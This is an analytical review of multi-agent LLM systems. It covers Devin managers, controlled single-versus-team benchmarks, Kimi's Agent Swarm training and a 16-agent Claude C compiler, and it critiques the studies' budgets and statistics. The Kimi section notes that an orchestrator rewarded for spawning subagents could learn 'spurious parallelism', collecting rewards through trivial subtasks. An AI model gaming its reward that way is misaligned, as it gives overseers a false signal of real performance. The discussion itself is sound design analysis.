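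### Managers and their child agents

Devin has been able to manage other Devins since March 2026. According to Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), the manager starts a child Devin for each part of a task and resolves any conflicts between the children's changes. Each child has its own virtual machine and a fresh context, and tests its changes before reporting back. The manager can read a child's full trace and send it corrections while it works.

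The suggested uses are easy to divide. In one, a separate child checks each page of an application in a new colour scheme. In another, the manager writes reusable instructions for each part of the job before the children replace an icon library throughout a codebase. When the children's jobs are this similar, the manager can make many of the choices in advance.

On larger projects, Yan found that managers gave overly prescriptive instructions, which backfires when the manager has little information about the codebase. Managers also acted as if their children shared their state, so a manager might refer to a file that existed only on its own machine. One child's discoveries didn't reach the others, because by default the children didn't send the manager messages to pass on. Yan attributes this to their training, which had never required it. Cognition has worked on all three problems and says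 it is still making improvements.

Yan says that in the designs that work, "writes stay single-threaded" and other agents contribute intelligence rather than actions. Managed Devins don't fully fit that description, because several of them can change code at once. They still follow a narrower rule, under which each separable piece of work has one writer.

Cognition sells the products it describes, and its figures come from its own use of them. Its advice has also suited what it was selling, which was a single agent in 2025 and reviewers and managers in 2026. Its admissions about SWE-1.5 and the managers are more convincing than the successes it reports, because the admissions don't help it sell anything. The company has kept moving towards longer-running agents. In November 2026 it launched Devin Bots, which can oversee software projects for days or weeks, according to *Cognition launches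 Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026).

Yan still sees little adoption of swarms in which many agents write in parallel, though the post gives no usage data, and calls free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". Yan acknowledges demonstrations in which many agents built a web browser or a C compiler, but notes that those projects had simple, checkable tests of success, which most software lacks. Google has since released a preview of *Swarm*, in which named agents split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

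## Controlled comparisons: the same models and budgets, with and without subagents

Anthropic's evaluation of its Research system did not show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from spending more tokens. Several research groups have since tried to separate the two effects by giving teams of agents and single agents the same models, tools and budgets.

The largest of these comparisons is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations (each one model in one arrangement on one benchmark) across four benchmarks. The latest version adds a benchmark on fixing software and another on using the command line, bringing the total to 260. Google's blog post about the study, *Towards a science of scaling agent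 systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), still gives the older figures, some of which have since changed a good deal.

### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Single: one agent does all the work in order, with at most 10 iterations, or passes through its loop.
- Independent: three agents work at the same time without communicating, and the system joins their outputs together. It doesn't compare the outputs or take a vote.
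- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three subagents over as many as five rounds, and each subagent gets three iterations per round.
- Decentralised: three agents with no orchestrator debate over three rounds until they reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also send each other a limited number of messages.

The centralised team is the closest to the orchestrator-worker cycle. The nine main models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from small models such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts and tools throughout. They also aimed to give each team the same total number of iterations as an agent working alone, so each agent in a team got fewer.

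### Results by task

| Benchmark | Tasks per configuration | Single agent's success rate | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 50 | 34.9% | Independent, +57% | Centralised, +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 100 | 31.8% | Independent, -35% | Decentralised, +9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 100 | 62.9% | Independent, -11% | Decentralised, +6% |
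| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 20 | 34.4% | Centralised, -19% | Independent, +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 20 | 52.2% | Independent, -15% | Hybrid, -2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 100 | 56.8% | Independent, -70% | Hybrid, -39% |

Changes are given as percentages of the single agent's score. On Finance-Agent, for example, centralised teams raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points, or 81%. Across all the benchmarks and teams, the average change was -0.3%.

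The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are much less certain than the others because each configuration had only 20 tasks. Across all models, hybrid teams solved 92 SWE-bench Verified tasks and single agents solved 94, a 2% loss. The gains on Finance-Agent and the losses on PlanCraft are far too large to dismiss as a difference of a few tasks.

### A diorite wall and a company merger

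Kim and colleagues print shortened traces from PlanCraft and Finance-Agent. The PlanCraft task is to craft a wall out of diorite, a type of stone. A single agent does this in three steps. It looks up the recipe, which calls for six pieces of diorite in a two-by-three grid, then moves the diorite into the grid and crafts the wall.

A centralised team assigns the recipe lookup to one subagent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. But the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third subagent does anything useful. Splitting the task doesn't shorten the sequence of steps, because an agent can't arrange the diorite before it knows the recipe or craft the wall before it has arranged the diorite. The split only adds messages, which use up some of the budget.

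In the financial example, a single agent searches the web for news of a merger, then does a shallow search of US company filings. It spends turns three to seven on further searches, one after another, and still covers too little. In the centralised team, one subagent covers regulation and news, another reads the filings, and a third examines how the merger affects the company's operations. None of them needs the others' results before it starts, and the orchestrator combines their findings.

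Difficulty alone doesn't explain the large gap between teams' results on Finance-Agent and PlanCraft. On a scale from 0 to 1, Kim and colleagues score the complexity of Finance-Agent at 0.41 and PlanCraft at 0.42. These scores aren't independent evidence, however, because they are based partly on how teams had performed.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. On 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 1 alone and 7 in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 alone and 10 in a team. When a single agent is already strong, a team has less room to improve on it but still spends tokens on coordination.

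The threshold comes from a regression, a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. Let z be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. Leaving aside some smaller terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z.

This reaches zero at z = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. That threshold is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from -0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number is exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

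Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the term for the threshold fails both of their stricter statistical tests. That term measures whether extra agents help less as the single agent improves. Its p-value is 0.105 when they allow for results on the same benchmark being related, and 0.084 when they correct for testing 19 terms at once. The term that passes both tests shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do well. Chance can also make extra agents seem to help less when the single agent is better, because a model that happens to do badly alone on 20 tasks will tend to look better in a team, and one that happens to do well will tend to look worse.

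The threshold is a rough guide at best. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each solved 30% of the tasks alone. In a centralised team, GPT-5's score rose to 45% and GPT-5 mini's fell to 15%.

The full regression explains about 37% of the variance in held-out results, down from 51% in the first version. A simpler formula using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. In the first version, the extra work of coordination also hurt performance on tasks with many tools, but that effect is no longer statistically significant in the latest version.

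According to Kim and colleagues, the regression correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. For three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best on BrowseComp-Plus, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time.

These newer models also gained more from an orchestrator than the main group of models, which had gained almost nothing on the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 went from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. All of these models date from 2025, so the gains and losses may be quite different in size for current models.

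### Errors in the traces and errors in the answers

Google's blog post reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with an orchestrator limited the amplification to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents gave 17.2 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. Single agents failed about 53% of the tasks on the original four benchmarks, so even a team that failed every task would have made only 1.9 times as many errors.

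The two figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are hard to interpret for independent agents, which don't coordinate and for which Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures. The other measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. On the original four benchmarks, independent teams failed 63% of the tasks and centralised teams 54%, which gives ratios of 1.18 and 1.01.

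There is some evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. The rate at which agents failed to use something they had already established was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised teams. But more communication creates new errors. Coordination failures rose from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones.

Kim and colleagues built on a classification of failures by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Its first version covered five open-source systems and 150 tasks, and human experts identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the later dataset has 1,642 traces from seven systems.

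The classification sorts failures into three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists 44.2% as problems with the system's design, such as an agent ignoring its instructions; 32.3% as misalignment between agents, such as one carrying on with an unclear request instead of asking about it; and 23.5% as poor verification, such as approving a wrong result. A single agent can also fail in many of these ways, for example by ignoring instructions or checking its work badly. Counting failures in multi-agent traces therefore doesn't show how many a single agent would have avoided.

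Cemri and colleagues tried giving agents clearer roles and improving the orchestration, but this wasn't enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their expectation that better models alone wouldn't remove every kind of failure. More recently, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures in more detail, partly to detect them earlier.

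### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues say that they matched total iterations and reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, but their settings and measurements don't seem to fit this. A single agent could use at most 10 iterations, while three subagents could use 45, at three each per round for five rounds. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralised teams averaged 27.7. The two had nearly the same average success rate, but single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens.

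*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for comparing a single agent with a team when their resources are unequal. If the single agent does at least as well with no more resources than the team, the team gained nothing from coordination. To show that coordination helps, the team must beat a single agent that had at least as many resources. By this rule, the losses on PlanCraft count against coordination, since the teams apparently had more resources and still did worse. The gains on Finance-Agent are weaker evidence that coordination helps, because the teams may have won by doing more research.

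A higher limit might not have helped the single agents much, though. They averaged 7.2 turns out of a possible 10, so many must have stopped before reaching the limit. LangChain noticed something similar with its single agent. One benefit of subagents may be that they get models to keep working.

A truly equal budget would have a different drawback, because each of three subagents would get about a third of what a single agent gets. This is fair on cost, but developers often use subagents to spend more tokens than fit in one context window. Tasks with only a few thousand reasoning tokens don't test this use well, unless the agents also read very long documents. The study also scores only success and cost, so a team gets no credit for reaching the same answer sooner.

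Using identical prompts may also have worsened the teams' results. Kim and colleagues didn't tune the prompts for each model, and they acknowledge that tuning them for each arrangement could change the results, as better prompts did for Anthropic's lead agents.

### Equal thinking tokens on multi-hop questions

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) sets the budget in thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while it reasons, excluding the prompt and the final answer. Multi-hop questions require finding several facts in sequence. For example, to say where a film's director was born, you first have to work out who directed it. The models had no tools, so they could use only what they already knew and the text they were given.

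The single agent got the whole budget. In one of the five team designs, a planner split the question into roughly independent subtasks, workers solved them in parallel with equal shares of the budget, and another model combined the results. In another, two agents answered independently and then criticised each other's answers. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

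| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, none of the arrangements could reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, parallel subtasks scored 3 to 5 points lower than the single agent. Debate almost matched the single agent by 10,000 tokens, and it scored higher on some combinations of model and questions.

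The budgets were upper limits, and the models often used less. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 300 on average as a single agent. A team of agents working in sequence used about twice as many but answered fewer questions correctly, 337 of 1,175 compared with the single agent's 389. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed but more often led it away from the question.

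Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. If the agents write M using only C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a summary can't contain more evidence about the answer than the material it summarises. A perfect reasoner would therefore do at least as well with C as with M.

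Real models don't make perfect use of a long or messy context. In a test with one model, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the context's tokens with random ones. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30%, but the sequential team was clearly ahead at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it.

The theorem also doesn't apply when subagents gather their own information, as they do in Anthropic's Research feature, because M then contains facts that aren't in C. Multi-hop questions are also hard to parallelize, because each step depends on the one before.

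Giving agents different information helps only if they share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, different parts of the evidence about four candidates. Every copy saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate and two of the six that favoured the right one. After a debate, the group was right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. The same model with all the evidence in one prompt was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. In just 6% of cases, all five copies mentioned every criterion that only some of them had seen. Larger models would probably do better, but CooperBench found that stronger models also struggle to use what their partners tell them.

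### How much of the gain comes from dividing the task

When several agents work on the same question with the same information, most of the gain comes from the extra tokens they use. Splitting the work does itself seem to help if the parts of a task are independent and the agents have to gather information, but these experiments don't isolate how much.

The first claim has the better evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed an experiment in which five agents answer a question and then debate it. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote on the agents' first answers 74.7%, and the debate 71.5%. The extra attempts therefore raised accuracy by nearly 8 points, and the debate then lowered it by about 3. Without the majority vote for comparison, the debate would appear to add 4.5 points.

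The same audit covers nine studies, but six of them are sceptical audits, so the sample isn't representative. In 123 comparisons a team beat a single attempt, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the baseline was a vote or something similar. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports a more favourable result on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With comparable compute, voting scored 68.7%, debate 70.0%, and a "mixture of agents", in which a model combines the answers of several others, 71.4%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's similar mixture, using Llama 3.1 8B, scored 7 points below voting on the same benchmark.

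Adding a planner or a critic usually brings little benefit for its cost. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), these additions cost 79% more than a single agent with an improved prompt and raised the average score by 0.015, which wasn't a significant difference. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a planner gave a weaker model a modest benefit for 43% more money. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 78.7% of the 729 business tasks alone and 78.8% with a planner, and was cheaper alone. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), one- and two-agent systems had similar pass rates on microscopy tasks, but single agents used up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test.

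Teams of agents do better when a person designs them for a task that can be divided. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tested six systems that design their own teams. A vote over five attempts by a single model generally beat them, often at less than a tenth of the cost, although two strong models gained from teams on very hard mathematics. The researchers then built a set of problems about several investors, where each investor's profits can be calculated separately from long tables of share prices. The automatically designed teams still lost to voting, but a team that the researchers designed themselves gave a better balance of accuracy and cost with every model tested except GPT-4o.

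In that team, one agent turns the problem into a fixed structure. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and a third does the calculations. The team handles all the investors in parallel. An ordinary program starts the agents and picks the winner, so the gain may come partly from replacing a model's judgment with reliable code, as well as from dividing the work.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of team with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1. On ten mostly short-answer benchmarks, five of the teams did worse than the single agent, and the sixth gained 3 points with 27% more tokens. But on GAIA, which requires searching and reading files, a team called Jarvis solved 46.7% of the questions, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. Jarvis has a controller that plans the task and hands parts to other agents.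 The other five teams scored within 2 points of the single agent on GAIA. These GAIA results come from a single run on 165 questions.

Dividing a task can save tokens because an agent reprocesses its whole context at every step. In the earlier example, ten companies need 12 lookups each, and every lookup returns 2,000 tokens. By the last lookup, a single agent with a large enough context window has processed about 14.3 million tokens of earlier results, counting repeats. Ten subagents that each look up one company process about 1.3 million between them. Many providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens. In Anthropic's Research system, the subagents' additional searching outweighed any such saving.

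## Kimi's Agent Swarm: a model trained to decide when to parallelise

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, to direct subagents. In a mode called Agent Swarm, the model decides how many subagents to create and what each should do. Anthropic, by contrast, taught its lead agent to delegate by writing rules of thumb into a prompt. Cognition found that its managers delegated badly in ways that Yan traced to their training.

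### From 100 subagents to 300

The idea came from a Moonshot employee who was trying to have Kimi collect stock-market information every day. According to the help page Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, she was writing her hundredth line of if-else rules when she realised she was building a multi-agent system by hand. In Agent Swarm, nobody defines the roles or the order of work in advance. If a user asks for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, for example, the orchestrator can create a search specialist for each niche and merge their results into a table.

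Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, gives limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task. The company raised these to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps in April 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. Agent Swarm now runs on Kimi K3, a larger model from July, and the help page gives essentially the same limits as for K2.6. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot has since released another model, K3.1 Pro.

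A K2.5 run that used all 100 subagents would average about 15 tool calls per subagent, and a K2.6 run with all 300 would average about 13 steps. At full size, the swarm therefore suits large numbers of short tasks. Most of Moonshot's demonstrations are of this kind. In one, the swarm collected more than 200 essays by the investor Paul Graham, and in another, 100 subagents matched a CV to 100 jobs and produced a tailored version for each. A 100-page literature review was different. Subagents wrote its sections in parallel, which LangChain had stopped doing because the sections didn't fit together. Moonshot hasn't published scores for any of these demonstrations.

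### Why parallel work is hard to learn

The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that Moonshot trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average.

This works less well with subagents, because dozens of agents may take hundreds of steps and receive a single score at the end. If the answer is wrong, one subagent may have misread a page, or the orchestrator may have given it the wrong task. Even a correct answer doesn't show that every subagent completed its task correctly. And if all the agents learned at the same time, each would have to adapt to others whose behaviour kept changing.

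The Kimi Team therefore trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were "frozen", meaning they ran on fixed earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator received their reports as outside information, much like search results. To save computing power, the team began with small models as subagents and switched to larger ones later.

Because the subagents are frozen, they don't learn to write better handoffs or to recognise which of their discoveries another subagent might need. The orchestrator can still learn to write instructions that suit the subagents' existing abilities.

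The reward for each attempt has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The orchestrator earns r_parallel for creating subagents and r_finish when they complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much r_parallel and r_finish count.

The first extra term is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on a single agent even though it could use many. A model that already works well alone will probably delegate badly at first and score lower when it does, so training only on results could discourage delegation before the model gets good at it.

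But rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents can teach it to create useless ones, which the Kimi Team calls "spurious parallelism". The second extra term counters this by rewarding subtasks that get finished, though an orchestrator could still collect both rewards by assigning trivial subtasks. The team reduces the weights of both terms to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result.

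The average number of parallel subagents rose gradually during training, along with accuracy. This fits the idea that the orchestrator learned to use subagents because they helped. But the Kimi Team doesn't report a training run without the extra terms, so we don't know how much difference those terms made.

### Counting critical steps

Training also limits how long each attempt can take, measured in critical steps. The Kimi Team divides a run into stages. In each stage the main agent acts, usually in one step, and may start a group of subagents. The stage ends when the slowest of them finishes. Over T stages,

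critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) ),

where S_main(t) is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i. This is the serial depth of the run as the orchestrator has arranged it.

Suppose the orchestrator starts three subagents in the first stage, which take 4, 6 and 10 steps, and two in the second, which take 5 and 8. The table shows the effect of adding a fourth subagent to the first stage. It leaves out the final step of writing the answer.

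| Arrangement | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Critical steps | Steps by all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three subagents, then two | 1 + 10 | 1 + 8 | 20 | 35 |
| New subagent takes half of the 6-step job | 1 + 10 | 1 + 8 | 20 | 35 |
| New subagent takes half of the 10-step job | 1 + 6 | 1 + 8 | 16 | 35 |

Splitting the 6-step job saves no time, because the 10-step job still has to finish. Splitting the 10-step job saves four steps, after which the 6-step job is the longest.

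The measure doesn't reflect total work. If the orchestrator started a second copy of every subagent to repeat the same work, the total would rise from 35 steps to 68, but the critical steps would stay at 20. The three-term reward doesn't penalise total work either, although Moonshot says its reinforcement learning also includes a reward for using fewer tokens.

A limit on critical steps pushes the orchestrator to delegate. If the limit is 50, an agent working alone gets 50 steps, while ten subagents in a single stage can take up to 490 between them. The Kimi Team also wrote training tasks that are hard to finish within such limits one step at a time. Some require searching many independent sources, and others require several lines of reasoning that come together late. Other tasks involve analysing long documents and downloading many files.

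None of the prompts told the model to work in parallel, but Moonshot chose tasks where doing so would help. The orchestrator therefore got plenty of practice in dividing suitable tasks, but probably much less in recognising tasks that don't divide well. Moonshot's published swarm results cover search, downloading, reading and long-form writing. To test whether the model decides *when* to parallelise, Moonshot would also need to include tasks like crafting in PlanCraft, where Kim and colleagues found that every kind of multi-agent team did worse than a single agent.

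### Results on deep and wide search

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single agent on three benchmarks. BrowseComp tests deep search, where finding one obscure fact can take many steps. WideSearch tests gathering facts from many sources into a table. Moonshot's own In-house Swarm Bench covers open-ended web search, mass downloads, reading more than 100 documents, and writing more than 100,000 words. In the first BrowseComp row, the single agent fails any task that exceeds its context window. In the rows with "context clearing", the agent discards its history when it reaches a limit and continues.

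| Model and benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5, BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 |
| K2.5, BrowseComp, single agent with context clearing | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 |
| K2.6, BrowseComp, single agent with context clearing | 83.2% | 86.3% | 3.1 |
| K2.5, WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 6.3 |
| K2.5, In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.7 |

The Kimi Team highlights a 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp, but the gain falls to 3.5 points when the single agent can clear its context. Subagents help when the context window is too small, but discarding text also helps and is much simpler. The smaller figure is a fairer estimate of what the swarm adds, though it comes from single runs.

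The WideSearch score is an item-level F1, which combines the share of an agent's entries that are correct with the share of all correct entries that it found. An agent that fills in 100 entries and gets 80 right, when the full table should have 120, scores 2 × 80 / (100 + 120), or 72.7%. This is close to the single agent's average of 72.8%, reported in the technical report's introduction. The single agent had no context clearing on this benchmark either, so part of Agent Swarm's 6.3-point gain may also come from avoiding context overflows.

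Moonshot designed the tasks in its own benchmark to reward splitting work up, and mass downloads and long documents appear in both the benchmark and the training tasks. A large gain on this benchmark is good evidence that the training worked on the kind of task it was meant for, but much weaker evidence that it worked on other kinds.

The strongest result is the time saved on WideSearch. The Kimi Team measured how long each system took to reach a given F1 score, so the comparison holds quality fixed. The swarm was about 3 times as fast as the single agent at a target of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at 70%. Between those targets, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to over 7.0 in the team's units. The swarm's time more than doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.6, although the team calls it "near-constant".

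Moonshot AI's launch post gives the same saving in critical steps, then converts it to a speed-up of up to 4.5 times in actual time. The two can differ because some steps take longer than others. The post also reports an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, equivalent to a fivefold speed-up, but doesn't identify the tasks.

The speed-up seems to be smaller for deep search. According to Moonshot AI's help page, the swarm needs about 40% fewer critical steps on BrowseComp than a single agent that manages its context, which makes it roughly 1.7 times faster. A smaller speed-up makes sense because the steps of a deep search often depend on one another. But the accuracies given with this figure, 15.9% for the single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, are far below those in the technical report, and Moonshot doesn't explain the difference.

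### Cost, and what the training itself added

The published results don't include total tokens for the swarm or the single agent. The closest available estimate is on the help page, which says that a swarm task uses "roughly several times" the credits of an ordinary agent task.

A swarm can finish faster than a single agent while doing more total work. If every step takes the same time, the ratio of the swarm's total work to the single agent's is the average number of agents working at once divided by the speed-up. At a speed-up of 4.5, a swarm with an average of 4.5 agents busy does the same amount of work as one agent, and a swarm with 20 busy does about 4.4 times as much.

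This matters for the accuracy gains too. In the BrowseComp test, the main agent could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so even a modest swarm could do far more searching than fits in one context window. Moonshot hasn't published a comparison with a single agent given at least as many resources, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule requires. A vote over several single-agent attempts would have been a useful comparison.

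The results also include no comparison between the trained orchestrator and the same model before this training, given the same subagents and a good prompt. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from training the orchestrator and how much from simply letting a model use subagents.

Moonshot's single agents have caught up with its earlier swarms. A single K2.6 agent scored 80.8% on WideSearch, slightly above K2.5's swarm, though K2.6 could also drop old search results, which K2.5 could not. K3 has a context window of a million tokens, about four times the size of K2.5's. A single K3 agent scored 90.4% on BrowseComp without context management, according to Moonshot AI's launch post *Kimi K3*. That is 4 points above K2.6's swarm. It scored 91.2% when older text was compressed once the context reached 300,000 tokens, according to Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*, which doesn't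 list a swarm score.

K3 is also a stronger model, so this doesn't test whether subagents still help. A larger context window removes one reason to use them for deep search, but it doesn't speed up a long list of lookups. K3 still used more than 20 subagents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events.

### K2.5 in an independent test

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested K2.5 as an orchestrator outside Moonshot's product. In the study, ten models directed subagents on 400 problems of eight kinds. All ten used the same software and could choose subagents from the same pool of smaller models, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

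| Orchestrator | Average over eight tasks | Wide search | Batch download |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 38.7 | 87.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 31.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 35.2 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 | 29.6 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 12.1 | 36.5 |

K2.5 ranked ninth of the ten overall. It came second at finding the cause of software failures and in a treasure hunt with two kinds of subagent, but did poorly on two tasks similar to those Moonshot had trained it for. On batch downloads, four of the six small models in the pool scored higher working alone than K2.5 did when directing the whole pool.

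Gao and colleagues also measured how many subagents each model ran at once and how much time this saved. K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. A model can evidently learn to start many subagents without becoming equally good at arranging their work.

This isn't a fair test of Agent Swarm as Moonshot sells it. K2.5 learned to direct versions of itself, but here it had to choose among other companies' models from short descriptions. Gao and colleagues also barred the main agent from using tools or answering on its own, and hid part of the task from it. It therefore couldn't choose to do a simple job itself, one of the choices Moonshot's training was supposed to teach. For the same reasons, the wide-search score of 12.1 can't be compared with Moonshot's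 79.0. The test does suggest that K2.5's skill at delegating may not carry over well to unfamiliar subagents and software.

A language model graded how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and merged the subagents' results. Merging consistently got the lowest marks across the ten models, with the largest drops on wide search and long-form writing. Gao and colleagues improved performance on several tasks without training by summarising lessons from earlier runs and adding them to the orchestrator's context.

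## Sixteen Claude agents building a C compiler

The C compiler that Yan mentioned came from an experiment with no orchestrator. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for two weeks, choosing their own tasks and sending each other no messages. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini wanted one that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel is written mostly in C, but the agents wrote the compiler in another language, Rust.

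### How the agents shared the work

Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a text file with a name like "parse_if_statement.txt" to a folder in the shared repository. Git rejects an upload from anyone who hasn't downloaded the latest changes, so if two agents claimed the same task, the second found the first one's file and had to pick another task. After claiming a task, an agent did the work, merged the other agents' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its task file. The harness then started a new session in a fresh container, repeating this cycle endlessly.

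A new session had no memory of earlier ones. Carlini told the agents to keep notes on the project's status in the repository, and an agent stuck on a bug would often list the approaches that had already failed. The agents therefore shared information only through files. Most agents picked the "next most obvious" problem, but Carlini gave a few standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation.

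Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. The pairs in CooperBench did much worse even though they could send messages, probably in part because they never got to test the merged program. Carlini's agents merged everyone's changes before each upload and could run the tests on the result. Locks worked less well for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, when it used them among agents of equal status.

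### Results and limits

Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust; Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) counted 106,000 in 351 files. The compiler built Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It also compiled the game Doom and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL.

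It had several weaknesses, which Carlini tried hard to fix, with only partial success:

- An x86 computer runs its first start-up code in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60, so it hands this part to GCC, a long-established free compiler.
- The agents' assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
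- The compiled programs ran more slowly than those from GCC with all its optimisations turned off.
- New features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before. Carlini added stricter automatic tests to stop agents from uploading such changes, but the problem never went away.

Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but it couldn't compile any large real project, so the move to Opus 4.6 made a difference. It is harder to tell how much using 16 agents helped. If all 16 ran around the clock, the same sessions would have taken one agent 32 weeks, but a single agent might have needed fewer sessions, and Carlini doesn't report a run with one Opus 4.6 agent and the same budget. Lecture slides from UT Austin sensibly treat the experiment as proof of capability and not as a reason to use 16 agents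 by default.

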